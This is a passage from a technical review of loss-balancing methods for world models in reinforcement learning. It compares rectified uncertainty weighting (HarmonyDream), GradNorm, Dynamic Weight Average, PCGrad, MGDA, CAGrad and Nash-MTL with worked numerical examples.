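The formula was not new. For a single absolute error, uncertainty weighting gives exactly this formula, L/σ + log σ, and LibMTL's code computes half of that expression for every loss. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also list an earlier method, Impartial Multi-Task Learning, that learns scaling factors meant to bring every loss to 1. Ma and colleagues' contribution was to recognize that observation and reward prediction are competing tasks inside a world model, and to balance them as whole tasks.

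The method takes a few lines of code. Ma and colleagues add three scalar variables s_i to the model, set σ_i = exp(s_i), multiply each loss by exp(−s_i), add the log terms, and train the scalars with the rest of the model. They report no effect on training time. DreamerV3 splits the dynamics loss into two terms with the same value, so they first recombine the two in a fixed proportion and one scalar weights both.

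### The rectified version

If the reward loss becomes very small, its weight 1/σ becomes very large. At L_r = 0.0001 it would be 10,000. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced log σ with log(1 + σ):

Σ_i (L_i/σ_i + log(1 + σ_i))

The condition for the best σ is now

−E[L]/σ² + 1/(1 + σ) = 0

or σ² = E[L](1 + σ). The positive solution of this quadratic equation is

σ = (E[L] + √(E[L]² + 4E[L])) / 2

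and each loss contributes σ/(1 + σ), which is always less than 1. If the dynamics loss is 3, as in the earlier example of normalization, the two versions compare as follows:

| Loss | Value | Weight with log σ | Contribution | Weight with log(1 + σ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_o | 25 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0385 | 0.96 |
| L_r | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| L_d | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

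The change hardly affects the weights of large losses, because 1 + σ is then close to σ. For very small losses, σ is close to the square root of the loss, so the weight for L_r = 0.0001 is about 100 instead of 10,000. The weight still has no upper limit, but it rises much more slowly as the loss shrinks.

This also steadies the gradient. The gradient of a squared error shrinks in proportion to √L as the loss L falls, so a weight of roughly 1/√L keeps its length about the same. A weight of 1/L would make it grow without limit as the reward prediction approaches perfection.

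*Transfer learning based physics-informed neural networks for solving inverse problems* (2022) had already made a similar substitution for a different reason. It applies uncertainty weighting to networks that model stresses in engineering structures, and replaces log α² with log(1 + α²) to keep the total loss from becoming negative. A negative total is harmless, since only gradients affect training, but the change also restrains the weights.

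Rectification makes the balance depend on the units of each loss again. If the rewards are ten times larger, the squared error L_r rises from 0.1 to 10, and its contribution rises from 0.27 to 0.92. This is a much smaller change than the hundredfold increase under fixed weights. Averaging the pixel errors instead of summing them has a larger effect. It reduces L_o to 0.002 and its contribution from 0.96 to 0.04, so the reward loss becomes the larger of the two. With log σ, neither change would affect the balance.

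### The rectification ablation

Ma and colleagues compared the two versions on Quadruped Run, where a simulated four-legged body learns to run. With log σ, the reward weight became excessively large, the dynamics loss diverged and the agent scored lower than with log(1 + σ), which kept training stable. The log σ version also did worse on DMC Remastered, the control tasks with randomly changing graphics.

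They attribute the divergence to the reward weight, and the formula suggests how it could happen. If the reward loss falls to 0.0001 while the dynamics loss is 3, the reward weight is 30,000 times the dynamics weight. Under Adam, the dynamics loss would then have very little influence on the shared parameters, and the encoder could fill the latent state with information that the transition model cannot predict. As the dynamics loss rose, its inverse weight would shrink, when the model needed it to grow. For example, if L_d rose from 3 to 30, its weight would fall from 0.33 to 0.033.

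The rectified loss has the same feedback when losses are large, because its weight is then also close to 1/L. It mainly prevents the reward weight from growing large enough to start the process. Designers using either version should therefore monitor the unweighted dynamics loss, because the weighted loss will stay near 1 even as the model gets worse.

The unrectified form can still work. *EDELINE*, the diffusion-based Atari model from the earlier discussion of small features, minimizes w L + log(1/w) for its observation and reward losses, which is the same formula with w = 1/σ. It has no Dreamer-style dynamics loss, the term that diverged in Quadruped Run. Its loss for predicting the end of an episode has a fixed weight of 1.

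### The weights that HarmonyDream learns

Ma and colleagues plotted the learned weights during training on two of the Meta-world robot tasks. The reward weight was higher for Lever Pull than for Handle Pull Side. The best fixed weight was also higher for Lever Pull, at 100 compared with 10. Ma and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method finds suitable weights. It is encouraging, but with only two tasks the order would match by chance half the time.

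The learned weights depend only on the sizes of the losses, so the higher weight for Lever Pull implies that its reward loss was smaller. A smaller loss needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the total loss, but that amount may not be right for either task.

Rectification may help here by accident. Two of the three fixed-weight tasks had done better when the weighted losses were unequal, and rectification does not fully equalize them. If L_o were 25 and L_r were 0.25, the ratio of the weights would be 100 without rectification and about 41 with it. The rectified loss therefore falls between the two hand-set values that worked best.

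The weights need time to reach these levels. Ma and colleagues train the model once every five environment steps, or about 50,000 times in a run of 250,000 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. For σ_o to rise from 1 to 26, its logarithm must grow by 3.3, which takes at least about 10,000 updates, a fifth of the run. The method adds no new setting to tune, but the model's learning rate now also controls how fast the balance shifts. This could matter when an agent discovers a new source of reward. If σ_r has adapted to a loss of 0.001, the rectified weight is about 31, and a sudden loss of 5 contributes about 155 to the total until the model learns to predict the new reward or the weight falls.

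*DyMoDreamer* (2025), an Atari agent, extends DreamerV3 with a separate encoding of the moving parts of each frame and adds three losses to the world model. When its designers replaced their fixed weights with the rectified loss, the agent matched its usual results only in Pong and did worse in Krull, Boxing and Road Runner. They suggest that the inherited learning rate was too high for the weights.

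That explanation is hard to reconcile with the listed learning rate of 0.0001. Unless the weights had their own learning rate, Adam would change each one by only about 0.01% per update. The designers also mention the number of losses, which seems a more likely cause. Fixed weights can limit the influence of a minor regularizing loss, but HarmonyDream pulls all losses towards similar contributions, so each additional loss reduces the influence of the observations and rewards.

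### What loss size leaves out

In the two-factor toy case, one loss can dominate completely even when both losses are equal. When the one-dimensional latent state holds the irrelevant factor a and discards the reward factor b, both losses equal 1. HarmonyDream then gives both a weight of 0.62, which has no effect because the model would switch to b only if w_r > 99 w_o. Starting from an untrained model doesn't help either, because the losses are then 101 and 1 and the rectified weights have a ratio of 63, which is still below 99. The reward loss of 1 is as bad as it can be, since a constant guess would give the same loss, but HarmonyDream's formula doesn't take this into account.

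Equal losses also do not imply equal gradients. The unrectified weights have a ratio of 250, which made the reward gradient 16 times as long as the observation gradient in the earlier calculation. On the same assumptions, the rectified weights, with a ratio of 70, would make it about 4.4 times as long. The reward would then influence the shared parameters more than the observations would, even though its weighted loss is less than a third of the observation loss.

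Learned weights also cannot resolve a gradient conflict, because multiplying two gradients by positive numbers changes their lengths but not the angle between them. In *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*, Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026) trained one network to make ten predictions about *World of Tanks* battles and described three distinct problems: gradients of very different lengths, gradients that conflict, and tasks that progress at different speeds. Weights based on loss size address only the differences in gradient length, and do so indirectly.

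The method also balances only the quantities to which a designer attaches a σ. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rectified loss to train one agent on 26 Atari games, with one σ for each game. The image and reward losses within a game share that σ, so the weighting does not change their ratio. This can keep one game from dominating another, but it cannot keep the image loss from dominating the reward loss within a game.

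Ma and colleagues acknowledge that little theory supports their choice and that the method rests mainly on "empirical and intuitive observations". They suggest that future work find better measures of each task's contribution than the scale of its loss.

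## Balancing gradient norms

Gradient norms are one candidate for the better measure that Ma and colleagues call for. Unlike the size of a loss, the norm (length) of its gradient is unaffected by constant terms and reflects any rescaling in the decoder and the reward head. Balancing norms also addresses the main difficulty that Elich and colleagues found in multi-task training.

In the running example, equalizing the gradients required a reward weight of only 16, compared with 250 for equalizing the losses. The same reasoning gives a reward weight of about 10 for Meta-world, where the loss gap is 100 to 1. That weight was the best value tested for Handle Pull Side but not for Lever Pull.

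### How GradNorm sets the weights

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjust the loss weights during training to bring the gradient norms to chosen targets. Each training step has six parts:

1. Take a set of shared parameters W, usually the last layer that all the tasks share. For each task i, compute the norm g_i of the gradient of L_i on W. The weighted gradient then has norm G_i = w_i g_i.
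2. Average G_i over the tasks to get Ḡ.
3. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training. Divide the result by its average over the tasks to get r_i, which is above 1 for a task whose loss has fallen relatively little.
4. Give each task the target norm Ḡ r_i^α, where α is a constant chosen in advance.
5. Add up the gaps |G_i − Ḡ r_i^α| and take one gradient step on the weights w_i to reduce the sum.
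6. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

The fifth part treats the targets as constants, because otherwise the optimizer could close the gaps by shrinking the weights towards zero. This part takes little compute once the norms are known. G_i is proportional to w_i, so the derivative of the gap with respect to w_i is g_i if the weighted gradient is longer than its target and −g_i if it is shorter. The final rescaling stops the weights from changing the overall learning rate.

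With α = 0, every target equals Ḡ and the loss history has no effect. Raising α gives larger gradients to lagging tasks. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.12 for artificial tasks that differed mainly in scale and α = 1.5 for tasks on indoor scenes.

### Two losses with norms of 10 and 0.1

Suppose the observation gradient has norm 10, the reward gradient has norm 0.1, and α = 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the dynamics loss and hold both norms fixed:

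| Stage | w_o | w_r | Weighted observation norm | Weighted reward norm | Target Ḡ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| On the way | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.15 | 2.58 |
| Balance | 0.0198 | 1.980 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

At balance, 10 w_o = 0.1 w_r and the weights add up to 2, so w_o = 0.2/10.1 ≈ 0.0198. Both weighted gradients then have a norm of 0.198, the harmonic mean of the two original norms, which is much closer to the smaller one. GradNorm therefore reaches balance here mostly by shrinking the observation gradient, by a factor of about 50, while the reward gradient less than doubles. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the shared parameters would learn far more slowly. Adam cancels any shrinkage common to both gradients, so with Adam only the ratio of the weights matters.

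Chen and colleagues updated the weights with Adam at a learning rate of 0.025. At that rate, w_o needs about 40 updates to fall from 1 to 0.02, while HarmonyDream's weights can need thousands. However, a step of 0.025 is larger than the target of 0.02, so w_o could overshoot and become negative, which would train the model to make its images worse. Chen and colleagues report unstable updates when a large α pushed some weights too close to zero. A designer could avoid negative weights by learning the logarithm of each weight, as HarmonyDream does.

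*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gaps in language models trained on both a single reward per answer and a teacher's predictions for every word. The reward loss's gradient was about 1,400 to 13,000 times as long as the teacher loss's, depending on the model and task. If this ratio is κ and the weights add up to 1, GradNorm gives the teacher's loss a weight of κ/(1 + κ) and the reward loss only 1/(1 + κ). In a controlled comparison on school mathematics problems, models trained with GradNorm earned less reward during training than models trained with a fixed mixture of the losses or with the reward loss alone.

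Jiang and colleagues conclude that GradNorm nearly turns off reinforcement learning. This overstates the change in balance, since the weighted reward gradient is still as large as the teacher's. GradNorm removed the reward gradient's large size advantage, which may have been warranted in this case. In a longer run with a different model, training collapsed at step 358 with GradNorm, compared with step 221 with the fixed mixture.

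### Results on artificial tasks and indoor scenes

GradNorm was first tested on regression tasks that shared most of their structure but had outputs of different scales. When two tasks' outputs differed in scale by a factor of 100, equal weights kept the network from learning the task with the smaller outputs. GradNorm raised that task's weight and lowered the test loss, measured relative to each task's starting loss. It was also more stable than uncertainty weighting.

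On the NYUv2 indoor scenes, Chen and colleagues trained one network to estimate depth, label objects and predict surface orientation. Compared with equal loss weights, GradNorm with α = 1.5 reduced the depth error from 0.944 to 0.925 metres, the labelling error from 70.1 to 67.8 and the orientation error from 0.192 to 0.174. On a larger version of the dataset, they trained 100 networks with random fixed loss weights, and none matched GradNorm after 15,000 steps. Networks tended to do better the closer their loss weights were to GradNorm's average weights.

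These results make GradNorm a plausible way to find loss weights without a search. But the experiments used fixed datasets with many labelled pixels per image for most tasks, whereas a world model trains on a changing buffer with one reward per step.

### Noisy rewards and stuck losses

The exponent α raises the target gradient norm for a task whose loss has fallen proportionally less than average, whether other tasks have crowded it out or it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the observation loss has fallen from 125 to 25, which is 20% of its starting value, and the reward loss from 0.125 to 0.1, which is 80%. The average ratio is 0.5, so r_o = 0.4 and r_r = 1.6. The target norm for the reward gradient is four times that for the observation gradient with α = 1, and eight times with α = 1.5. If the original norms are still 10 for observation and 0.1 for reward, α = 1 gives weights of about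 0.005 and 1.995.

Scaling up the reward gradient helps if the model has neglected the reward. But if 0.1 is the reward loss's noise floor, the reward gradient averages to zero across batches while remaining nonzero on each one, and GradNorm scales up this noise. Suppose a shared parameter receives a steady observation gradient of 1 and random reward gradients with a standard deviation of 4. Adam's running mean m averages 1 and √v is about √17 ≈ 4.1, so the parameter moves in the useful direction at about a quarter of the speed it would have without the noise. Even with α = 0, where the noise would have a standard deviation of 1, the speed would fall to about 70%.

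Uncertainty weighting makes the opposite mistake when it gives too little weight to a reward that the model could still learn to predict. Neither method measures whether the remaining error is reducible.

Chen and colleagues found a related problem when classifying photographs of faces. Their classifiers for glasses and head pose quickly learned to always predict the most common answer, and no weighting improved them. They warn that GradNorm tends to keep increasing the weights of such tasks, and suggest detecting these tasks and removing them from the calculation. GradNorm still did well on the other tasks, reducing gender classification error from 18.6% to 14.4% at the higher resolution. A reward head that always predicts zero because rewards are rare would be stuck in the same way. More weight might help it, but only if the batches contain some rewards.

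GradNorm works poorly on DreamerV3's dynamics loss because free bits remove that loss's gradient whenever the divergence is below 1 nat. The gradient norm is then zero, and no weight can bring it to the target. The zero also lowers the average norm, so the observation and reward gradients tend to exceed their targets. GradNorm reduces their weights, and its rescaling shifts the difference to the dynamics loss's weight. If the divergence later rises above 1 nat, the dynamics gradient returns with a very large weight. It would be better to give the dynamics loss a fixed weight outside GradNorm.

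### When the data change

GradNorm's measure of progress assumes that the starting loss and the current loss are computed on the same data, but a world model's training data changes as the agent learns and collects more. DreamerV2's runs on Meta-world began with 5,000 random steps and went on to 250,000, so the first batches came from at most 2% of the final data, all collected before the agent had learned anything.

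The starting loss can be misleadingly high or low. If a random agent earns almost no reward, a reward head whose initial predictions happen to be near zero may have a squared error of 0.001. When the agent later finds rewards and the loss rises to 0.1, it is 100 times its starting value. If the observation loss is then at 20% of its starting value, α = 1 would make the target norm for the reward gradient 500 times that for the observation gradient.

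A twohot reward loss could have the opposite problem. It can fall from about 5.5 at the start to 0.1, or 2% of its starting value, because the head has learned that rewards are usually zero. With α = 1, the reward gradient's target norm would then be about one-eleventh of the observation gradient's, just when the agent needs to learn what the rare rewards depend on.

When a network's starting loss depends heavily on its random initial parameters, Chen and colleagues recommend using a theoretical value instead, such as ln C for a classifier with C classes. This value is repeatable, but it doesn't account for changes in the data. Setting α = 0 removes the starting loss from the method, which then only equalizes gradient norms.

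### Dynamic Weight Average

Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, kept GradNorm's idea of balancing the rate of progress but dropped the gradients. Their method, Dynamic Weight Average, compares each task's average loss over the last epoch, a full pass through the data, with its average over the epoch before:

ρ_k = L_k(t − 1) / L_k(t − 2)

It then sets the weights with a softmax, scaled so that they add up to the number of tasks K:

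w_k = K exp(ρ_k / T) / Σ_j exp(ρ_j / T)

A task whose loss is falling slowly has a higher ρ and gets more weight. The temperature T, set to 2, controls how strongly the weights react to ρ.

The method needs only the values of the losses, so it adds almost no computation. *M2H* (2025), a network that estimates depth and labels objects from a single camera, uses it instead of GradNorm for this reason.

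However, Dynamic Weight Average can do very little to correct a large difference in scale. Multiplying a loss by 1,000 leaves ρ unchanged. As long as no loss is rising, every ρ lies between 0 and 1, so at T = 2 the largest weight is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the smallest. If the observation loss halves in an epoch while the reward loss stays the same, the weights are 0.88 and 1.12, which would barely change a loss gap of 100 to 1. The method's effect was often small in Liu and colleagues' tests. On street scenes, their own network's labelling score was 53.3 with Dynamic Weight Average and 53.0 with equal weights.

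Changing data can have a much larger effect. If new rewards make the reward loss jump tenfold while the observation loss holds steady, the weights become 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 90. If the reward loss stays there for the next interval, ρ returns to 1 and the weights become equal again, even though the model hasn't learned to predict the new rewards. Comparing recent losses limits how long an outdated value affects the weights, but it can't distinguish slow learning from harder data. Ma and colleagues raise this objection to using the method in world models, and HarmonyDream outperformed it in their experiments.

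### Extra computation, choice of layer and Adam

GradNorm needs a separate gradient for each loss. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, notes that this requires a backward pass through each task's own layers, though measuring the norms at only some of the shared layers saves time. When Chen and colleagues measured them at the last shared layer, GradNorm lengthened training on NYUv2 by only about 5%. Measuring at an early layer of a Dreamer-type encoder would take more compute, because every loss would need its own backward pass through the encoder and possibly through many time steps of the transition model. SLAW avoids these passes by estimating gradient size from fluctuations in the losses.

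The choice of layer also affects the result. Suppose the image reconstruction gradient is 100 times as long as the reward gradient at the last shared layer, but only 20 times as long at an earlier one, because gradients from different pixels partly cancel. Weights that equalize the norms at the last layer then make the reward gradient five times as long as the reconstruction gradient at the earlier layer. In Dreamer, the choice isn't obvious because the encoder and the transition model both contribute to the latent state. Liu and colleagues left GradNorm out of their comparison because they would have had to choose the layers by hand for each architecture.

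An experiment in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) supports the earlier point that Adam does not prevent domination. When trained on data sources of different scales, the model fitted the high-scale source first and the low-scale source last, with both Adam and plain gradient descent.

GradNorm works with Adam only if the losses share one optimizer. According to *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019), scaling a task's gradient has no effect if each task has its own Adam optimizer, because each optimizer cancels the scale. For the same reason, GradNorm's weights barely change how fast the decoder and the reward head learn under Adam. Under plain gradient descent, the weights in the worked example would slow the decoder's learning by a factor of 50, so it may be better to apply them only to the shared parameters.

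### Evidence from world models

No published work appears to have tested GradNorm on the observation and reward losses of a world model. Ma and colleagues compared HarmonyDream with uncertainty weighting, Dynamic Weight Average and Nash-MTL, which treats weighting as a bargaining problem. They gave gradient-based methods less attention because these mainly address gradient conflict, but that reason doesn't apply to GradNorm, which changes only the lengths of gradients. Peché and colleagues described GradNorm in their study of *World of Tanks* but did not test it.

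GradNorm is still in use elsewhere. *A Hybrid Virtual Element Method and Deep Learning Approach* (2025) uses it to balance the losses of a network that models bending beams, and *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) applies it to a search for numbers that satisfy a set of constraints.

A newer variant lets the designer choose a ratio other than 1. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fixes the ratio between the norms of a language model's main and auxiliary gradients at each step. If the two norms are equal and the angle between the gradients is φ, their sum is √(2 + 2 cos φ) times as long as either one. This factor is 1.41 when the gradients are at right angles and zero when they point in opposite directions, so balanced norms can still produce no update.

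The closest use in a world model is in *FLEX-WAM*, by Khorrambakht, Amigo and colleagues (2026). Their model builds on Dreamer 4's architecture and predicts future observations and the robot's actions, but not rewards. Every 500 training steps, they backpropagate each loss separately and measure its gradient norm on the shared part of the network. They divide each loss weight by this norm and by the square root of a running average of the loss, aiming to give both losses equal gradients.

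After equalizing the gradient norms, the method weights the losses unequally, depending on how much noise training has added to the observations and actions. When the actions are clean and the observations noisy, the model is learning to predict what an action will do, so the observation loss gets most of the weight. When the observations are clean and the actions noisy, the action loss does. Because the norms are measured first, these weights do not also have to compensate for differences in scale.

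Khorrambakht and colleagues did not test the model without gradient balancing, so its good predictions are not evidence that balancing helps. One of their experiments suggests that balancing alone was not enough to keep the model responsive to actions. On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, they trained a version without a feedback rule that gives the model more practice at predicting the results of actions. This version presumably still balanced the gradients, but it became less responsive to actions as training continued. Adding the rule kept the model responsive.

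Other recent models that predict both video and actions do not use such measurements. *XPACE* (2026) and *OpenWAM* (2026) weight the two losses equally. *OpenWAM* averages the video loss over the predicted values and the action loss over time steps, so the video's larger size does not by itself make its loss larger. The gradients of the two losses can still differ in norm.

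## Changing gradient directions

Gradients with balanced norms still cancel if they point in opposite directions. Another family of methods, from multi-task learning, accounts for the angles between the separate gradients when combining them into one update.

Gradient conflict is a different problem from domination. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict alone is harmless, because the summed gradient is still the right direction for reducing the summed loss. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss surface curves sharply. A step along the longer gradient then lowers the corresponding loss by less than the gradient predicts and raises the other loss by more. In their two-parameter illustration, Adam stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

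### Two small cases

Suppose the shared part of a world model has only two parameters. In the right-angle case, the observation gradient is g_o = (10, 0) and the reward gradient is g_r = (0, 0.1). One gradient is 100 times as long as the other, but they do not conflict. In the conflict case, g_o is the same and g_r = (−0.1, 0.1), so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.71.

A training step subtracts ηd from the parameters, where d is the update vector and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, a loss with gradient g falls by η(g · d). In the right-angle case, the plain sum of the gradients is d = (10, 0.1), which lowers the observation loss by 100η and the reward loss by 0.01η. In the conflict case, the sum is (9.9, 0.1). Its dot product with the reward gradient g_r is −0.98, so every step raises the reward loss.

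A loss weight can change the direction of the summed gradient. With w_o = 1, any reward weight between 50 and 100 lowers both losses in the conflict case. The reward loss rises if the weight is below 50, and the observation loss rises if it is above 100. The four methods below all produce a weighted sum of the original gradients with no negative weights, so they can be compared by the reward weight each implies.

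### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, checks the dot product of each pair of gradients. If it is negative, PCGrad replaces g_i with

g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

which is at right angles to g_j. It corrects g_j in the same way against the original g_i and adds the results. With more than two losses, it corrects each gradient against the others in random order.

In the right-angle case the dot product is zero, so PCGrad changes nothing and the 100-to-1 domination remains. In the conflict case the dot product is −1 and ‖g_r‖² is 0.02, so the observation gradient becomes (10, 0) + 50 × (−0.1, 0.1) = (5, 5). The reward gradient becomes (0, 0.1), and the update is (5, 5.1). PCGrad therefore stops the update from increasing the reward loss, but the reward loss falls by only 0.01η, compared with 50η for the observation loss.

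Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point both corrected gradients are zero and training stops, even if the summed loss could go lower. They consider this unlikely in practice because the noise in small batches keeps the cosine between the gradients from being exactly −1.

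A second theorem shows that one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as a plain step if the gradients conflict enough, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. In the conflict case, the gradients easily meet their condition, which is a cosine below about −0.03, but the step would have to be more than four times the largest one that the convergence theorem allows. The second theorem therefore applies to situations where plain gradient descent overshoots. It also concerns the summed loss, to which a small reward loss contributes little.

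PCGrad raised performance by more than 30 percentage points when Yu and colleagues tested it on multi-task reinforcement learning. They trained one agent on several tasks, which is a different problem from balancing the losses of one world model.

### MGDA and CAGrad

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that minimizing a weighted sum of losses makes sense only if the tasks do not compete. They instead look for a Pareto-optimal solution, where no change of parameters lowers one loss without raising another. Their method adapts Désidéri's multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to deep networks.

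MGDA chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. For two losses the formula is

w_o = (g_r − g_o) · g_r / ‖g_o − g_r‖², w_r = 1 − w_o

with w_o clipped to lie between 0 and 1. For more losses, Sener and Koltun start from equal weights. They repeatedly find the gradient that has the smallest dot product with the current sum, and use the two-loss formula to shift weight towards it.

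In the right-angle case, w_o is 0.01/100.01, or about 0.0001, and the update is (0.001, 0.1), almost exactly the reward gradient. Both losses still fall by the same amount, 0.01η, because the observation loss is 100 times as sensitive to its parameter. An equal decrease is proportionally larger for a smaller loss, so a drop of 0.01 is 10% of a reward loss of 0.1 but 0.04% of an observation loss of 25. In the conflict case, the update is (0.001, 0.099), and the two losses again fall by equal amounts.

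Désidéri showed that MGDA's update either lowers every loss or is zero. It is zero at Pareto-stationary points, where some weighted average of the gradients vanishes. Every Pareto-optimal point is stationary, but a stationary point need not be optimal. A single zero gradient makes a point stationary. For example, once the reward loss reaches its noise floor, its expected gradient is zero. MGDA with exact gradients would then give the reward loss all the weight and stop training the shared parameters, even if the image loss could still fall without raising the reward loss. DreamerV3's free bits would also stop this training whenever they remove the gradient of the dynamics loss.

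*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) argues that MGDA and PCGrad can end at any Pareto-stationary point, so the result may depend on the starting parameters. Its method, CAGrad, stays closer to the average gradient g_0. It considers every update d within a distance c‖g_0‖ of g_0 and picks the one that maximizes the smallest g_i · d, so that the loss that improves least still improves as much as possible. The designer chooses c, where 0 gives ordinary gradient descent and very large values approach MGDA. CAGrad finds the update by solving an equivalent problem with only one unknown weight per loss, which avoids a search over millions of parameters.

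In the right-angle case, g_0 = (5, 0.05). With c = 0.5, CAGrad moves 2.5 units from there in the reward direction, to (5, 2.55), which reduces the imbalance from 100:1 to about 2:1. In the conflict case, the same c gives (3.2, 1.8), and the reward loss still rises, though less than under the plain sum. CAGrad would need c above 0.70 to stop the reward loss from rising.

Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss if c is below 1. Their bound on how long this takes grows with 1/(1 − c²), which is 1.3 at c = 0.5 and 5.3 at c = 0.9. In a toy problem, ordinary gradient descent with Adam got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set from all five.

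Converging to a minimum of the average loss does not always help a world model. In the two-factor toy case with equal weights, the average loss is lowest when the latent state discards the reward factor, so CAGrad may reach the wrong solution more smoothly. Liu and colleagues note that g_0 can be the gradient of another objective, such as a weighted sum that puts more weight on the reward loss, but the designer then has to choose that weight.

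### Nash-MTL

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each loss as a player whose payoff is g_i · d. The players must agree on an update of limited length, and if they fail to agree the parameters stay where they are. The mathematician John Nash proved that, under certain conditions, only one agreement satisfies four axioms:

- No other agreement makes one player better off without making another worse off.
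- The players' order does not matter.
- Removing options that the players did not choose does not change the outcome.
- Rescaling one player's payoff does not change the outcome.

The agreement maximizes the product of the payoffs. Because of the rescaling axiom, changing the units of the reward or averaging the pixel errors instead of summing them doesn't affect the update. Navon and colleagues consider rescaling the only axiom that is not a natural requirement for multi-task learning, but they defend it because without it a single large gradient could determine the direction of the update.

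The resulting update is d = Σ w_i g_i, with weights that satisfy

g_i · d = 1/w_i

for every loss. If the gradients are at right angles, each weight is 1/‖g_i‖. The right-angle case then gives 0.1 × (10, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.1) = (1, 1), a contribution of length 1 from each loss. If gradients conflict, the weights grow to compensate. With two losses and an angle φ between their gradients, solving the equations gives

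w_i = 1 / (‖g_i‖ √(1 + cos φ))

In the conflict case the weights are 0.185 and 13.1, and the update is (0.54, 1.31).

The square root is the same for both losses, so their weighted gradients have equal length. With only two losses, the Nash-MTL update therefore points in the same direction as the GradNorm update at balance with α = 0. Nash-MTL can give the weighted gradients unequal lengths only when there are three or more losses, as in Dreamer.

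Every payoff 1/w_i is positive, so each step lowers every loss to first order. Navon and colleagues also prove convergence for convex and non-convex losses, assuming that the gradients are linearly independent until the parameters reach a Pareto-stationary point.

### Comparing the updates

The updates have very different lengths, so the fairest comparison is for steps of equal length. The percentages below show how fast each loss falls compared with a step of the same length taken purely for that loss. A negative figure means the loss rises. In the right-angle case:

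| Method | Update | Implied w_r if w_o = 1 | Observation loss | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| PCGrad | (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (5, 2.55) | 51 | 89% | 45% |
| Nash-MTL | (1, 1) | 100 | 71% | 71% |
| MGDA | (0.001, 0.1) | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |

In the conflict case:

| Method | Update | Implied w_r if w_o = 1 | Observation loss | Reward loss |
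|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (9.9, 0.1) | 1 | 100% | −70% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (3.2, 1.8) | 36 | 87% | −27% |
| PCGrad | (5, 5.1) | 50.5 | 70% | 1% |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 71 | 38% | 38% |
| MGDA | (0.001, 0.099) | 99 | 1% | 70% |

PCGrad ends up at a reward weight just above 50, the point where the harm ends, and MGDA ends up just below 100, the point where the observation loss would start to rise. PCGrad is the least promising of the four for a world model with a neglected reward, because it does nothing about domination unless the gradients also conflict.

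Navon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a toy problem with losses of very different scale. The larger gradient dominated the updates from the plain sum, PCGrad and CAGrad, while MGDA favoured the smaller one. They also compared the methods on QM9, a dataset of molecular properties, measuring how far a joint network fell short of separate networks. The average shortfall was 178% for the plain sum, 126% for PCGrad, 121% for MGDA, 113% for CAGrad and 62% for Nash-MTL. A simple baseline that is unaffected by the scale of the losses came second, at 78%. On this dataset, correcting for scale evidently mattered more than removing conflict.

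Reaching the Pareto set does not guarantee a useful latent state either. In the two-factor toy case, every mixture of the two factors is Pareto-optimal, because storing more of the reward factor always makes the images worse. Once the decoder and reward head have adapted to a mixture, the two gradients on the encoder point in exactly opposite directions, so MGDA and PCGrad stop. Their guarantees therefore hold even for a latent state that has lost 99% of the reward factor.

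Adam can also partly undo these methods, because it rescales each parameter's update separately after the methods have combined the gradients. If PCGrad's update in the conflict case stayed at (5, 5.1), Adam would move both parameters by the same amount. That step would be perpendicular to the reward gradient, so the small reduction in the reward loss would disappear.

### Computing cost

Like GradNorm, all four methods need a separate backward pass for each loss. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, three backward passes instead of one make a training step on the shared part of the network about 2.3 times as long. In Peché and colleagues' *World of Tanks* study, training took 1 hour 36 minutes with equal weights and 4 hours 35 minutes with PCGrad. The average classification score (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.8030 to 0.8044. The researchers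 ran three trials and gave no confidence intervals, so the difference may be noise.

Sener and Koltun avoid the extra passes by measuring the gradients on the shared representation instead of on the shared parameters. They minimize the norm on the representation because the norm on the parameters can't exceed a fixed multiple of it. In a Dreamer-type model, they would use the gradients on the latent state, which take little compute to get from the decoder and reward head. But this shortcut relies on each loss coming from its own head on top of the representation, whereas the dynamics loss compares two outputs of the shared part itself.

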